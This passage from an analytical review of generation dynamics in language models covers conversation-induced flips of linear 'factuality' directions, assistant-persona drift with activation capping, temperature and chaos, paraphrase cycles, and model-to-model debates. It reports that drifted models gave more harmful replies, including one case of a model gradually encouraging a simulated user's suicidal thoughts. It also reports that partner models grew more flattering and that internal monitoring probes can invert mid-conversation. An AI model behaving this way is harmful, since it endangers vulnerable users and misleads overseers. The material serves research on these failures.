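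A direct test would continue the same openings with human text and with rollouts, then compare the density of the hidden states at each position. The results would support the claim if density fell more with length in the rollouts than in the human text, and if that fall predicted errors better than the unusualness of the text did. *Professor Forcing* (2016) tried to remove such differences through training. It used a second network to tell whether a recurrent network was reading real text or its own output, and trained the recurrent network to make the two indistinguishable, including in its hidden states.

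### Directions that change their meaning

A conversation can change what a hidden state represents without making the text incoherent. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this mainly in Gemma 3 27B in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They gave the model yes/no questions, each followed by "Yes" or "No", and recorded the hidden state at the answer. They then trained a linear classifier to separate factual from non-factual answers, to find a "factuality" direction in the space of hidden states.

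Their *margin* is the classifier's score for the factual answer minus its score for the non-factual one, summed over the questions. A question with scores of 3 and −2 contributes 5 to the margin. If a conversation changes those scores to −1 and 2, the question contributes −3, and the direction has flipped for that question.

A short prompt in which the user announced an "opposite day", followed by two false answers, was enough to make the margin negative for other questions too. The direction may therefore have tracked the expected answer rather than the true one. The team retrained the classifier with opposite-day examples so that it had to find a direction that worked both with and without the opposite-day prompt.

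Even this direction flipped in longer conversations. The researchers replayed two scripts that Gemma had not written. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The margin stayed positive for general questions but became negative for questions about the conversation's topic. Gemma's own accuracy on the questions changed similarly.

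| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness script | After the chakra script |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not given |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not given | 0% |

The chakra results are clearer because the correct answers about machine consciousness are disputed. Accuracy on general facts barely fell, which is evidence against a general breakdown. When an answer flips, the hidden state may have crossed into the region where the model normally represents the opposite answer, rather than into an empty one. The study cannot confirm this because it did not measure the density of hidden states.

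To test whether the flips required the model to write its own replies, Lampinen and colleagues repeated the user's side of the consciousness conversation and let Gemma respond, changing the user's messages only where its replies made this necessary. The flips were similar to those from the replayed script, so the content of the conversation was enough to cause them without self-generation. However, the researchers made this comparison for only one conversation and describe the results as qualitatively similar, so self-generation may still have a small additional effect.

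Other scripts suggest that the role the model plays matters. When two copies of a model argued for and against being conscious, the direction flipped as the speaker changed. Science-fiction stories caused much weaker changes. A story about a civilisation inside the sun had almost no effect, and one about a conscious language model had a somewhat larger effect. The changes were weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma than in the 27-billion one, and the 4-billion model showed little change.

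These flips limit what internal monitoring can show. A classifier trained on short prompts to detect false statements may give the opposite reading later in a conversation, even though the classifier has not changed. In some tests, steering the model along a fixed direction also had opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

### Drift away from the assistant persona

A related direction tracks the character a model is playing. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, such as an editor, a jester or a ghost, and generated 1,200 answers per role. For each role, they averaged the hidden states in a middle layer over the tokens of the answers that expressed the role, and they did the same for the model's default behaviour. The Assistant Axis is the default average minus the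 average of the fully played roles. A high position on the axis means the model's state resembles its normal assistant persona.

They then had three other language models act as users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations per topic. The tested models stayed in the assistant range in conversations about coding and writing, but drifted towards the other end in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. This happened in all three tested models, whichever model acted as the user.

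The drift seems to depend more on the user's latest message than on accumulated error. Using only the content of a user's message, Lu and colleagues could predict 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply would fall on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it would move from the previous reply. Requests for a checklist or a technical explanation kept the model in its assistant persona, while emotional disclosures and demands that it describe its inner experience moved it away. A feedback loop could still operate through the user, whose messages respond to what the model has said.

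Drift along this axis makes some faults more likely, though it is not itself a fault. In a separate test, the team asked Qwen 3 32B to play a role in the first turn, then made a harmful request in the second. The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The role also mattered, as the model gave more harmful answers as a demon than as an angel, even though the two roles were about equally far from the assistant.

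Moving from the assistant's region towards the other end of the axis may take a model away from its later training and back towards characters it knows from its original training text. Developers teach the assistant persona in a later stage, after the model has learned to predict text by many kinds of author and character. The main directions that separate the roles were nearly identical in Gemma before and after this later stage. The default assistant was also close to one extreme of the main direction, with most roles further towards the middle.

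Lu and colleagues limited the drift with *activation capping*. If v is the direction of the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest permitted position, the method replaces each hidden state h by

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where ⟨h, v⟩ is the state's position on the axis. With τ = 2, a state at 0.5 moves up to 2, while a state at 3 stays where it is. The best settings applied the cap in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of general ability. This figure comes from prompts that deliberately assigned a harmful persona. For drift that develops over a conversation, the evidence consists of individual case studies, including one in which Llama gradually came to encourage a simulated user's suicidal thoughts and capping reduced the harm.

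## Temperature, order and chaos in generation

In a model with a limited context window, the prompt's influence on the generated text eventually disappears, and the temperature largely determines how long that takes. Text also changes from repetitive to incoherent as the temperature rises, and researchers disagree about whether this change is a true phase transition.

### How long a prompt matters

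A *Markov chain* is a random process in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to text generation. The state is the text in the context window, which holds at most K tokens. Once the window is full, each new token replaces the oldest one. Because the window then stays the same length, its exact contents can recur, which is impossible while the context is still growing.

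Sampling from the full distribution gives every token some probability, so the model can get from any full window to any other in K steps. Zekri and colleagues use this to prove that the chain has exactly one *stationary distribution*, which gives the long-run probability of each window and is the same for every prompt. After enough steps, a rollout that began with a recipe is as likely to contain any given passage as one that began with a contract.

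A small example shows how temperature affects how long the first token influences later ones. Suppose a model reads only the last token, which is A or B, and repeats it with probability 0.9 at temperature 1. In the long run, half of its tokens are A. The first token's influence falls to 0.8 of its previous value at each step, so it halves about every three steps. At temperature 2, the probability of repeating falls to 0.75 and the influence halves at every step. At temperature 0.2, the probability of repeating is 0.99998 and the influence takes about 20,000 steps to halve.

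Zekri and colleagues saw the same pattern in a small transformer they trained on a sequence of zeros and ones, with a context window of three digits. It reached its stationary distribution after about 30 steps at temperature 2 and 300 steps at temperature 1. At temperature 0.2, it had not done so after a million steps.

For larger models, they prove a bound on the remaining influence of the prompt. After n tokens, the probability of any window differs from its long-run value by at most

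(1 − 2ε)^(⌊n/K⌋ − 1),

where ⌊n/K⌋ is n/K rounded down and ε is the smallest probability of getting from one full window to another in K steps. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of 1,000, there are about 10^4699 full windows, so ε can be at most 10^(−4699). The bound then stays practically at 1 for any rollout that a computer could ever produce. Convergence may be faster than the bound guarantees, but there are reasons to expect it to be slow. The prompt stays in the context word for word until the window has filled up, and at low temperatures a repetition loop can last for thousands of cycles.

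The theorem also does not show that the stationary distribution resembles human writing. A model that derails more easily than it recovers would produce mostly gibberish in the long run. The theorem does not cover greedy decoding or top-p sampling either, which give some tokens a probability of zero. If top-p sampling permanently locks a model into one of several loops, the prompt can determine which one.

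### What would count as a phase transition

Water freezes and magnets lose their magnetisation at particular temperatures. Physicists call such sharp changes *phase transitions*. Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages*, define a critical point by singular behaviour in an infinitely large system, such as a quantity becoming infinite at that point. For generated text, the size of the system is the length of the text.

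In a text of fixed length, every probability changes smoothly with temperature, so a steep change is a true transition only if it becomes sharper without limit as the text gets longer. Suppose that at each step one token has a logit of 5 and 1,000 others have a logit of 0, whatever came before. The model picks the first token 96% of the time at temperature 0.5 and 13% of the time at temperature 1. The text changes from almost constant to mostly random within a narrow temperature range, but the change is just as gradual in a text of a million tokens as in one of ten. A smooth change of this kind is called a *crossover*.

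Researchers often look for transitions by measuring *correlations*, or how much the token at one position reveals about the token at another. In an ordered phase, correlations level off at a positive value as the distance between positions grows. In a disordered phase, they typically decay exponentially. At a critical point, they usually follow a *power law*, in proportion to the distance raised to a negative power. An exponential correlation that halves every 100 tokens falls to a thousandth of its starting value over 1,000 tokens, while a power law with an exponent of −0.2 falls only to a quarter between distances of 1 and 1,000. Correlations in human writing also decay roughly as a power law, which has led some physicists to suggest that natural language is close to a critical point.

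### Evidence for a transition near temperature 1

In *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages*, Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima (2026) tested this idea with Pythia-160M. They generated texts at different temperatures, labelled each word with one of 18 parts of speech, and measured how strongly the positions of proper nouns were correlated. At temperature 0.4, the correlation levelled off above zero. At temperature 1, it followed a power law with an exponent of about −0.2. At 1.6, it decayed faster, although it was unclear from the data whether the decay was exponential.

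Their main evidence is how the correlations change with text length. They computed the *integrated correlation*,

τ = N × the variance, across texts, of the share of proper nouns,

where N is the number of words. Suppose half of the texts are stuck in loops in which 20% of the words are proper nouns, and the other half in loops without any. The variance is then 0.01 at every length, so τ is 10 for texts of 1,000 words and 20 for texts of 2,000. If every word instead had an independent 10% chance of being a proper noun, differences would average out within each text and τ would be 0.09 at both lengths. In the experiment, τ grew in proportion to N below a temperature of about 1 and levelled off above it. This is the dependence on length that a true transition requires.

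The repetitive texts repeated at different intervals. The number of peaks in their frequency spectrum, which indicate repeating patterns, grew with the length of the text, whereas a single limit cycle would produce a fixed set of peaks. In partly trained versions of the model, the transition was absent after 16 training steps but present after about 128. Nakaishi and colleagues therefore conclude that both the transition and the repetitive structures come from learning natural language. They found similar behaviour in larger models and in models trained on other languages.

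They also report that the fully trained model fits human text best near the critical temperature. This alone is weak evidence that language is critical, because training minimises log loss at a temperature of 1, so a good fit there is expected whether or not language is critical. It is still unclear why the correlations change form at about the same temperature.

The Markov-chain result limits what such experiments can establish. With a fixed window and full sampling, long-run averages change smoothly with temperature, and correlations must eventually decay exponentially. A true transition would therefore require the window to grow with the text. Pythia's window holds 2,048 tokens, and the published correlation curves come from texts of 1,024 words, so the context was still growing for most of each text. The linear growth of τ could stop in much longer texts, because Pythia's loops seem to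 retain a small chance of ending.

### A less clear picture in other models

Mikhaylovskiy (2025), in *States of LLM-Generated Texts and Phase Transitions Between Them*, had Qwen2.5-1.5B and Phi-3-Mini continue the opening of *Moby-Dick*. He represented each word by a vector and measured the similarity between words at different distances in the text. At low temperatures the text was periodic, and one passage kept cycling through the devouring of a man, a whale and a ship. The periodic signal vanished at a temperature of about 0.8 in both models.

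This estimate is approximate because the temperatures were 0.3 apart and each had only ten texts. The signal disappeared somewhere between 0.7 and 1.0, but there are too few points to tell whether the change was sudden or steep but smooth. Between these temperatures, correlations followed a power law up to about 2,000 words and decayed exponentially over longer distances. This suggests that the models wrote connected passages of limited length without the longer-range structure of a book.

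In *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) looked for transitions without choosing a text feature in advance. They measured how easily an ideal classifier could tell outputs at slightly lower temperatures from outputs at slightly higher ones. For Pythia-70M on one prompt, this measure peaked at temperatures of about 0.02 and 0.5. They call the three regimes separated by these peaks "frozen", "coherent" and "disordered".

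The outputs were only ten tokens long, so the experiment could not test what happens as text gets longer, and the results depended strongly on the prompt. Arnold and colleagues also found the upper change in a simple model that picks each word by its overall frequency, regardless of the other words in the text. Words do not interact in that model, so the change cannot be a collective one like the alignment of atoms in a magnet. They think it is better to call it a crossover, like the one in the example with 1,000 equal rivals.

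### Power laws without a critical temperature

Kühn and Rosenow studied the effect of temperature without a neural network. They built artificial languages in which a single symbol produces two symbols, each of those produces two more, and so on for ten levels, which gives a text of 1,024 tokens. The top symbol represents the text's general topic, and the lower ones represent subtopics and finally words. Because they knew all the rules, they could calculate the exact probability of every next token, apply a temperature and sample.

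Correlations followed a power law at every temperature tested. Raising the temperature weakened them and made them decay faster, but the change was smooth, with no plateau at low temperatures, no clear exponential decay at high ones and no special temperature in between. Versions of the language with strict rules about which combinations can occur gave the same result.

The explanation lies in the shape of the tree. Suppose each link between a symbol and one below it preserves a share q of the correlation. To get from one token to another r positions away, one has to go up about log₂ r levels and down again, so the correlation is

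q^(2 log₂ r) = r^(2 log₂ q).

The right-hand side is a power law for any q between 0 and 1. With q = 0.9, tokens 1,024 positions apart are connected by about 20 links and keep 12% of the correlation. Temperature changes q and therefore the exponent, but not the form of the decay. Kühn and Rosenow derive this formula for a simplified model, and it only approximates what happens when temperature acts on each next token.

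A power law is therefore not enough to show that a text comes from a critical point, which weakens the argument based on the form of the correlations in human writing. It does not refute the evidence from the growth of τ, because the artificial languages never produced the plateau that appears in Pythia at low temperatures. This is probably because they have a fixed structure and nothing like the copying that sustains repetition loops. At high temperatures, the correlations were also so weak that sometimes only three distances were left for fitting the curve.

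### Why discrete tokens prevent a clean exponent

Temperature regimes concern the statistics of many rollouts. *Chaos in reason* instead tested dynamical stability in R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with greedy decoding. The researchers added a tiny random vector to the prompt's *embeddings*, the vectors that represent tokens at the network's input, and compared the hidden states of runs with and without this change.

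In about 90% of pairs, both runs at first picked the same tokens despite the change, and the distance between their hidden states sometimes shrank. Eventually the difference was enough to change one token, and the distance jumped. The 1,000 answers about Richard Feynman had followed the same pattern.

A Lyapunov exponent describes how a difference between two runs grows gradually, averaged over many steps in which the difference stays small. In ordinary generation, the difference can hardly grow this way. The new input contains no trace of the disturbance as long as both runs pick the same token, and the difference is immediately large once they pick different ones. The derivative of a greedy choice is zero except at an exact tie, where it does not exist.

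Fitting an exponential curve to such a jump gives a growth rate that depends on how many tokens are measured and on the starting distance. Suppose the distance between two runs stays at 0.0001 for 99 tokens, then jumps to 0.5 at the 100th and stays there. The average growth rate is 0.085 per token over the first 100 tokens but 0.043 over 200, although the distance never grew gradually. With a starting distance of 0.000001, the rate over 100 tokens would be 0.13. In the experiment, exponential curves fitted poorly. The paper therefore also uses the *first-divergence time*, the number of tokens before the two runs first pick different tokens.

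The disturbance can survive while the tokens match because the altered prompt is still accessible to attention. Limiting attention to a very short stretch of recent tokens usually made the runs separate almost immediately. With a medium-length stretch, they often never separated, because they produced identical tokens until the altered prompt was out of reach, and from then on their inputs were the same. With a long stretch, they did separate, but later.

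Attention and the feed-forward layers tend to amplify small differences, while normalisation limits them. Differences grew in the first few layers, stayed level in the middle and shrank towards the end, so a difference can grow inside the network without changing the next token. The paper describes its results as signs of chaos. They show strong sensitivity to small differences, but the comparison of whole runs covers only one small model, and the estimates of fractal structure depend on the distance measure.

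### Feeding back an average token

Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, makes the exponent measurable by changing the loop. The model's input is a fixed prompt followed by a single vector x, from which it computes the probability of every possible next token. The loop then replaces x with the average of all token embeddings, weighted by these probabilities, instead of picking one token. If the model gives "is" a probability of 60% and "it" 40%, the new x lies between their embeddings, closer to "is". A reasoning method called Soft Thinking feeds back similar averages.

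This loop is a smooth map, so a small change in x causes a small change in the next x. Its derivative determines how much such a change grows:

derivative = (1/T) × Σ × J.

J is the network's *Jacobian*, a table of how strongly each number in the final hidden state responds to each number in x. Σ is the *covariance* of the token embeddings under the model's next-token probabilities. It is large if the model divides its probability among tokens with very different embeddings, and close to zero if one token has nearly all of it. (This form applies to models that use the same embeddings for input and output. For others, Σ combines the two sets.)

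With only two tokens, whose embeddings are 0 and 1, Σ is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the second token. If J is 4, the temperature is 0.5 and p is 0.5, the derivative is 0.25/0.5 × 4 = 2, so a small difference doubles. If p is 0.99 instead, the derivative is about 0.08, so a small difference shrinks to about 8% of its size. Differences therefore grow mainly when more than one token has a substantial probability.

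Temperature has two opposite effects on the derivative. At high temperatures, 1/T is small, and Jones proves that above some temperature every starting point leads to the same fixed point. At low temperatures, 1/T is large, but one token usually takes almost all the probability, and Σ shrinks faster than 1/T grows. The derivative can then become very large only when the top tokens are nearly tied. Chaos is therefore most likely at intermediate temperatures. In four long tests without steering, it appeared at temperatures between 0.63 and 1.9.

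Cycles and chaos in the loop depend on the network itself. If it passed x through unchanged and used the same embeddings for input and output, a quantity like energy would fall at every step, which would rule out both.

### Cycles, windows and chaos

Jones studied Qwen2.5-0.5B in most detail, varying the temperature and the strength of a steering vector added halfway through the network. The vector represented the difference between philosophical and neutral sentences. He called a setting chaotic if the Lyapunov exponent was positive and the loop did not repeat with any period up to 32 steps.

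On one grid of 262,144 settings, 30% were chaotic by this test. In a random sample of these, about three-quarters stayed chaotic for 100,000 steps, and the rest eventually settled into cycles. Random steering vectors also produced chaos, so the philosophical content was not the cause. Temperature alone produced chaos in 11 of 14 models tested on regular grids. Chaos also occurred with steering in a model with 70 billion parameters.

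*Periodic windows*, ranges of settings in which the loop repeats, lie between the chaotic settings. Taking the most likely token at each step converts each cycle to text. One cycle of period two reads "is it is it", and one of period three repeats a blank line followed by "The existence". Some settings support both cycles, and the starting vector determines which one the loop reaches.

The "is it" cycle disappears when the steering strength passes about 0.0628. Just beyond that value, the loop still moves slowly through the region where the cycle used to be, and it takes longer to cross the closer the strength is to the critical value. Crossing takes 14 rounds of two steps at a distance of 0.0001 from the critical value, and 144 rounds at 0.000003. A short formula predicts both figures from the network's derivatives, without fitting anything to the measured times. For four other points where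 a cycle disappears, Jones fixed his forecasts before running the tests, and 42 of 48 were correct to within one round.

Elsewhere, the period-three cycle doubles to period six, then 12, 24 and so on, until the behavior becomes chaotic. The logistic map does the same as r increases. Its first three doublings occur at r = 3, 3.449 and 3.544, so the first gap is about 4.75 times as wide as the second. For a large class of systems, the ratio between successive gaps approaches 4.6692, known as *Feigenbaum's constant*. In the language model, the last ratio Jones could measure was 4.6688. Near these cycles, the 896-dimensional system therefore behaves much like a one-dimensional one.

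In at least one kind of loop, text can repeat exactly while the underlying state varies chaotically. In one case, the same seven top tokens recurred in the same order for 2,000 steps, but the vector behind them never repeated. At the last position, the top token's probability varied irregularly between 0.235 and 0.254. The Lyapunov exponent was 0.091 per step, so small differences doubled about every eight steps.

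Jones also proved that three of the cycles exist, while the evidence for chaos is numerical. The proofs use *interval arithmetic*, which calculates with ranges guaranteed to contain the true values, so rounding errors cannot invalidate the result. One cycle has period eight. The other two, with periods two and three, exist at the same setting. Each cycle attracts all states sufficiently close to it, but the proofs guarantee this only within extremely small regions and do not show that the loop's usual starting point leads to any of the three.

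### Rounding errors and reproducibility

Whether a run is periodic or chaotic affects its reproducibility. Jones ran each of 192 chaotic and 192 periodic loops twice from the same starting point, changing only how the loops were grouped for processing. As in the Feynman runs, changing the grouping alters the rounding. The calculations used 64-bit numbers, which carry about 16 decimal digits.

| Type of loop | Loops tested | Vectors that came to differ by more than 1% | Loops whose most likely tokens differed in the last 500 of 1,500 steps |
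|---|---|---|---|
| Chaotic | 192 | 190 | 173 |
| Periodic | 192 | 10 | 7 |

Rounding error shrinks with each step near a stable cycle, but in a chaotic loop it grows at about the rate given by the Lyapunov exponent. With an exponent of 0.1, a relative difference of 10^(−16) takes about 320 steps to reach 1%. When Jones kept the arithmetic the same, all the runs matched to the last bit. Other small differences, such as those between two types of processor, would still grow in a chaotic loop.

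The clear contrast also depends on high precision. With bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the vectors separated within one or two steps at almost every setting, including the periodic ones.

### From the smooth map to ordinary generation

Jones's map feeds back an average of all tokens, whereas ordinary generation adds one token to the context. The map also replaces its single vector at every step instead of keeping a growing context that retains everything in the window. Ordinary sampling adds randomness as well. At temperatures near zero, the map approaches greedy decoding, but only for a model that reads just the fixed prompt and the latest token. Because of these differences, the map's exponents cannot be applied to ordinary generation. As of November 2026, Farid lists the exponent of ordinary generation as unmeasured.

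Tests with complete answers suggest that sensitivity has a limited effect on the results. Jones ran Qwen2.5-7B on 256 school mathematics problems in groups of 8 and again in groups of 16. Between the two runs, 21% of the answers changed with Soft Thinking, compared with 2.3% with greedy decoding. But Soft Thinking solved only 22% to 30% of the problems, while greedy decoding solved 89%. When Soft Thinking fed back only the most likely token instead of an average, 17.6% of the answers still changed, so averaging is probably not the main reason for the difference.

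Three reasoning models gave more accurate answers, but regrouping still changed 14.5% to 28.9% of them with Soft Thinking and 10.2% to 21.5% with ordinary sampled tokens. Nearly all of these changes were on problems where the model reached a token limit in at least one run. When both runs finished before reaching a limit, 3 of 480 Soft Thinking answers changed, and none of the 477 answers from ordinary sampling did.

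Jones also checked whether a chaotic loop predicts mistakes in ordinary sampled answers. On 4,000 multiplication problems, Qwen2.5-7B was 7.1 percentage points less accurate on prompts that made the smooth map chaotic. The gap disappeared after he controlled for problem difficulty.

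## Repeated rewriting and models talking to each other

Like Jones's smooth map, the rewriting loop replaces its whole state at every step, so exact cycles are possible in ordinary text too.

### Paraphrases that alternate

*Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* tested the rewriting loop on 1,000 English sentences and 400 Chinese ones. Eight models paraphrased the English sentences: three sizes of Qwen2.5, two of Llama 3, Mistral-7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. In each of 15 rounds, the model generated ten candidate paraphrases at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.9, and the most probable one became the input for the next round.

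The study measures how much two texts differ by *edit distance*, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. Dividing by length puts the distance on a scale from 0 for identical texts to 1. The *2-periodicity score* is then

1 − the average distance between each text and the one two rounds earlier.

If these distances are 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, their average is 0.2 and the score is 0.8. In one test, a single direct paraphrase differed from its source by 0.68. A loop whose text differed this much from its text two rounds earlier would score 0.32.

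On English sentences, Llama-3-70B scored 0.60, Mistral-7B 0.71, Llama-3-8B 0.72, GPT-4o 0.81, GPT-4o-mini 0.83 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.86. Qwen2.5-72B had an especially strong cycle in both languages.

Comparing all the rounds with each other gives evidence that the texts alternate, because the even-numbered texts resemble one another, as do the odd-numbered ones, but the two groups differ. In one example about the US Senate, the filibuster "serves as a safeguard" in rounds 7 and 9 but "acts as a protection" in round 8. The cycle is only approximate, since "a majority" also becomes "a simple majority" in round 9. A high score alone does not prove alternation, because a text that never changed would score a perfect 1.

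### Why the cycles have two steps

If B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is usually a good paraphrase of B. The study calls such tasks *invertible*, meaning that the earlier text is a valid answer when the model receives the later one. The instruction to paraphrase discourages the model from returning B unchanged, but not from going back to A, because the model's input doesn't show that A has already appeared.

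A simple model explains why the cycle has two steps rather than five or ten. Suppose every pair of wordings has a score for how well one paraphrases the other, the score is the same in both directions, and the loop always moves to the wording that scores highest with the current one. If it moves from A to B with a score of 0.7, returning to A would also score 0.7. From B, the loop therefore either returns to A or moves to a wording with a higher score, say C at 0.8. The score can't rise forever in a finite set of wordings, so (ties aside) the loop must end up alternating between two of them.

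The measurements fit this picture. The perplexity of each paraphrase, given the text before it, fell over the rounds. The study also measured *reverse perplexity*, the perplexity of the previous text given the new one. It started high and fell until it matched the forward figure, so by the end the step back was about as predictable as the step forward. The ten candidates also became more alike. In a test with GPT-4o-mini on longer passages, perplexity settled at 1.19, barely more than one plausible choice per token. The study does not establish why reverse perplexity falls, but the simple model predicts that it will.

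The cycle length changed to three rounds when the model also received the previous paraphrase and had to write something different from both texts. With the last two wordings ruled out, the one from three rounds ago is the natural one to reuse.

Other invertible tasks gave similar results on 300 paragraphs. The score was 0.80 for paraphrasing, 0.83 for clarifying, 0.86 for polishing, 0.65 for changing the level of formality and 0.87 for translating back and forth. The translation task itself makes the language alternate, so its score is evidence only that the text changes little between one version and the next in the same language. For polishing, a high score could also mean that the text has almost stopped changing.

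### Breaking the cycle

The cycle persisted under most changes to the setup, including choosing one of four prompts at random each round and rotating among GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The texts that other models wrote also became more predictable to Llama-3-8B over the rounds, so the models seem to tend toward similar wordings. Raising the temperature made the texts differ more, but the alternation continued until the output became nonsense.

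A prompt that demanded varied grammar and syntax weakened the cycle more clearly, as did editing 5% of the text at the end of each round.

| Change | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that demands varied grammar and syntax | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Inserting or deleting words at random | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Swapping words | 0.77 | 0.62 |

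Replacing words with synonyms probably has little effect because the models' own changes after the first round are mostly synonym replacements. Swapping the positions of words disturbs the sentence structure, which later paraphrases otherwise tend to preserve.

The study recommends sampling several paraphrases and picking one at random, instead of the most probable one. This weakened the cycle with little loss of meaning. Picking the least probable candidate also weakened the cycle, but those paraphrases strayed further from the original meaning. Even so, adding them to a news classifier's training data raised its accuracy from 83.1% to 84.4%, compared with 83.8% for paraphrases chosen for high probability.

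A chat program normally samples a single answer, which is close to picking a candidate at random. The main experiment kept the best of ten candidates, which probably makes the cycles look stronger than they would be in ordinary use.

### Rewriting that drifts or loses information

Changing the instruction can produce a loop that never settles. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (Tacheny, 2025) tested two prompts on an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, starting each loop from a sentence about music connecting people across cultures. The first prompt was to make the sentence slightly more natural without changing its meaning. The second was to summarise the text in one sentence and then negate the main idea in an abstract way. Each loop ran for 50 steps at a temperature of 0.8.

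Tacheny measured the similarity of the sentences' embeddings on a scale adjusted to match human ratings, where 1 means the same meaning. In the first loop, consecutive sentences had a similarity of 0.82 to 0.95, and similarity to the original levelled off near 0.75. The sentences formed one cluster up to step 18 and another from step 21 to the end. In the second loop, the sentences formed no stable cluster. Consecutive sentences mostly had a similarity between 0.2 and 0.6, and similarity to the original stayed mostly below 0.2.

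Neither loop oscillated, but this does not contradict the paraphrase study. Tacheny measured meaning, whereas edit distance measures wording, so two alternating phrasings of one idea would look like a single cluster by Tacheny's measure. The negation prompt also involves summarising and abstracting, which discard details that the next step cannot recover. Applying it twice therefore does not restore the original text and create a two-step cycle, as negation alone might.

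Tacheny concludes that the prompt, not the model, controls whether a loop settles. The experiment shows that the prompt matters, but it tested only one model, so it can't rule out that the choice of model matters too. It also used only one starting sentence.

Texts retold along a chain can converge while losing information. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) had models pass a text along a chain, each producing a new version from the previous one. They tracked toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length. Biases that would be negligible in one output accumulated and moved the texts towards attractors, more strongly for toxicity than for length. The outcome depended on the starting text, the instructions, the model and its size.

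A bias that is barely visible in one retelling can have a large effect over many. Suppose each retelling moves a story's positivity, on a scale from 0 to 1, a tenth of the remaining distance towards 0.8. A story that starts at 0.3 is at 0.35 after one retelling and 0.74 after 20. One that starts at 0.6 is at 0.78 after 20. The gap between them has shrunk from 0.3 to about 0.04, so a reader of the final versions could hardly tell which story started out gloomier.

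Facts can disappear in the same way. If each rewrite preserves a given fact with probability 0.99 and nothing restores it, the chance that the fact survives 50 rewrites is about 61%. If the loop settles into an exact cycle, the loss stops because no new versions are produced. Consistent with this, *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* reports that models with stronger cycles tended to preserve more of the original meaning. A cycle can therefore help accuracy even though it reduces variety, which may be the better outcome for someone who asks a model to polish a report ten times.

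### Pairs of models in debate

In a conversation, details from the first turn are still available at the twentieth, but so is every habit of style that either speaker has shown. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate 20 topics, including zoos, school uniforms and the death penalty, for 20 turns. One model received an argument for a proposal and the other an argument against it. Eight models debated copies of themselves, which Ko and Geiping call *self-play*. Seven of these also debated other models, in 17 pairings.

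The researchers turned each reply into an embedding of 384 numbers and subtracted the average for its topic, so the result reflected the speaker more than the subject. In self-play, where a model talks to a copy of itself, conversations from different models started in a common region and then moved apart. The same happened when both copies were neutral discussants, and repeated runs ended in similar places.

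Whether these regions are attractors is less certain. The main evidence is a score that divides the average squared distance between a model's final replies and those of the nearest other model by the spread of the model's own final replies. Ko and Geiping treat a score above 1 as a sign of separation, and all eight models pass, with scores from 1.50 to 4.08. But the score can never be below 1, because the average squared distance between two groups of points equals the sum of their spreads plus the squared distance between their centres. Two models with identical sets of replies would therefore score 2.

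Two other measurements in the paper are more informative. The first is the ratio of the distances between the models' centres to the spread of each model's own replies. It is above 2 for Gemini Flash, Qwen 3.5 and GPT-4o mini, and below 1 for the other five. The second is whether conversations that start on different topics become more alike, as they should if there is an attractor. Differences between topics shrank from the first turn to the last in the same three models and grew in the other five. The evidence for attractors is therefore reasonably good for three models and weak for the rest, although all eight may still have a recognisable style.

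### How one model pulls another

Ko and Geiping measure influence by drawing a line between the points where two models end up in self-play, then recording how far along it each model lands when they debate each other. Suppose model A ends at 0 in self-play and model B at 10. If A ends at 3 when paired with B, its *pull* towards its partner is 0.3. If B ends at 6, its pull is 0.4. B has moved further, so A is slightly dominant, by 0.1. The gap between them has shrunk from 10 to 3, a contraction of 70%.

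In the experiment, the gap between paired models shrank by 23.6% on average. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano came 68% closer, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash did not move closer at all. Claude Haiku moved least, with an average pull of 0.27, and dominated all its partners, by margins ranging from 0.54 over Nemotron to only 0.04 over Qwen 3.5. GPT-4.1 nano moved most, at 0.67, but it had only one partner, from the same developer, so this figure is weak evidence of how it would respond to other models.

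Ordinary variation between runs also inflates the pull. A model's self-play result is both the starting point of the movement and one end of the line, so random variation in that result counts on average as movement towards the partner. The differences between partners are more reliable than the absolute values. Much of the movement was also sideways, typically ending at a distance from the line of about 0.8 times the line's length.

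Another language model rated the replies for conversational traits on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude Haiku commented on the conversation itself far more than the other models did, averaging 0.33 in self-play, compared with 0.12 for Qwen 3.5. Its partners also commented on the conversation more than they had in self-play. Partners of GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 became more flattering.

A model can adopt its partner's manner without adopting its view. After each turn, the models rated their agreement with statements about the topic from 1 to 5. When no sides were assigned, each model settled at its own level and did not become steadily more extreme. In mixed debates, the GPT, Gemini and Qwen models tended to soften, while Grok kept its strong position.

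### A thousand rounds without a topic

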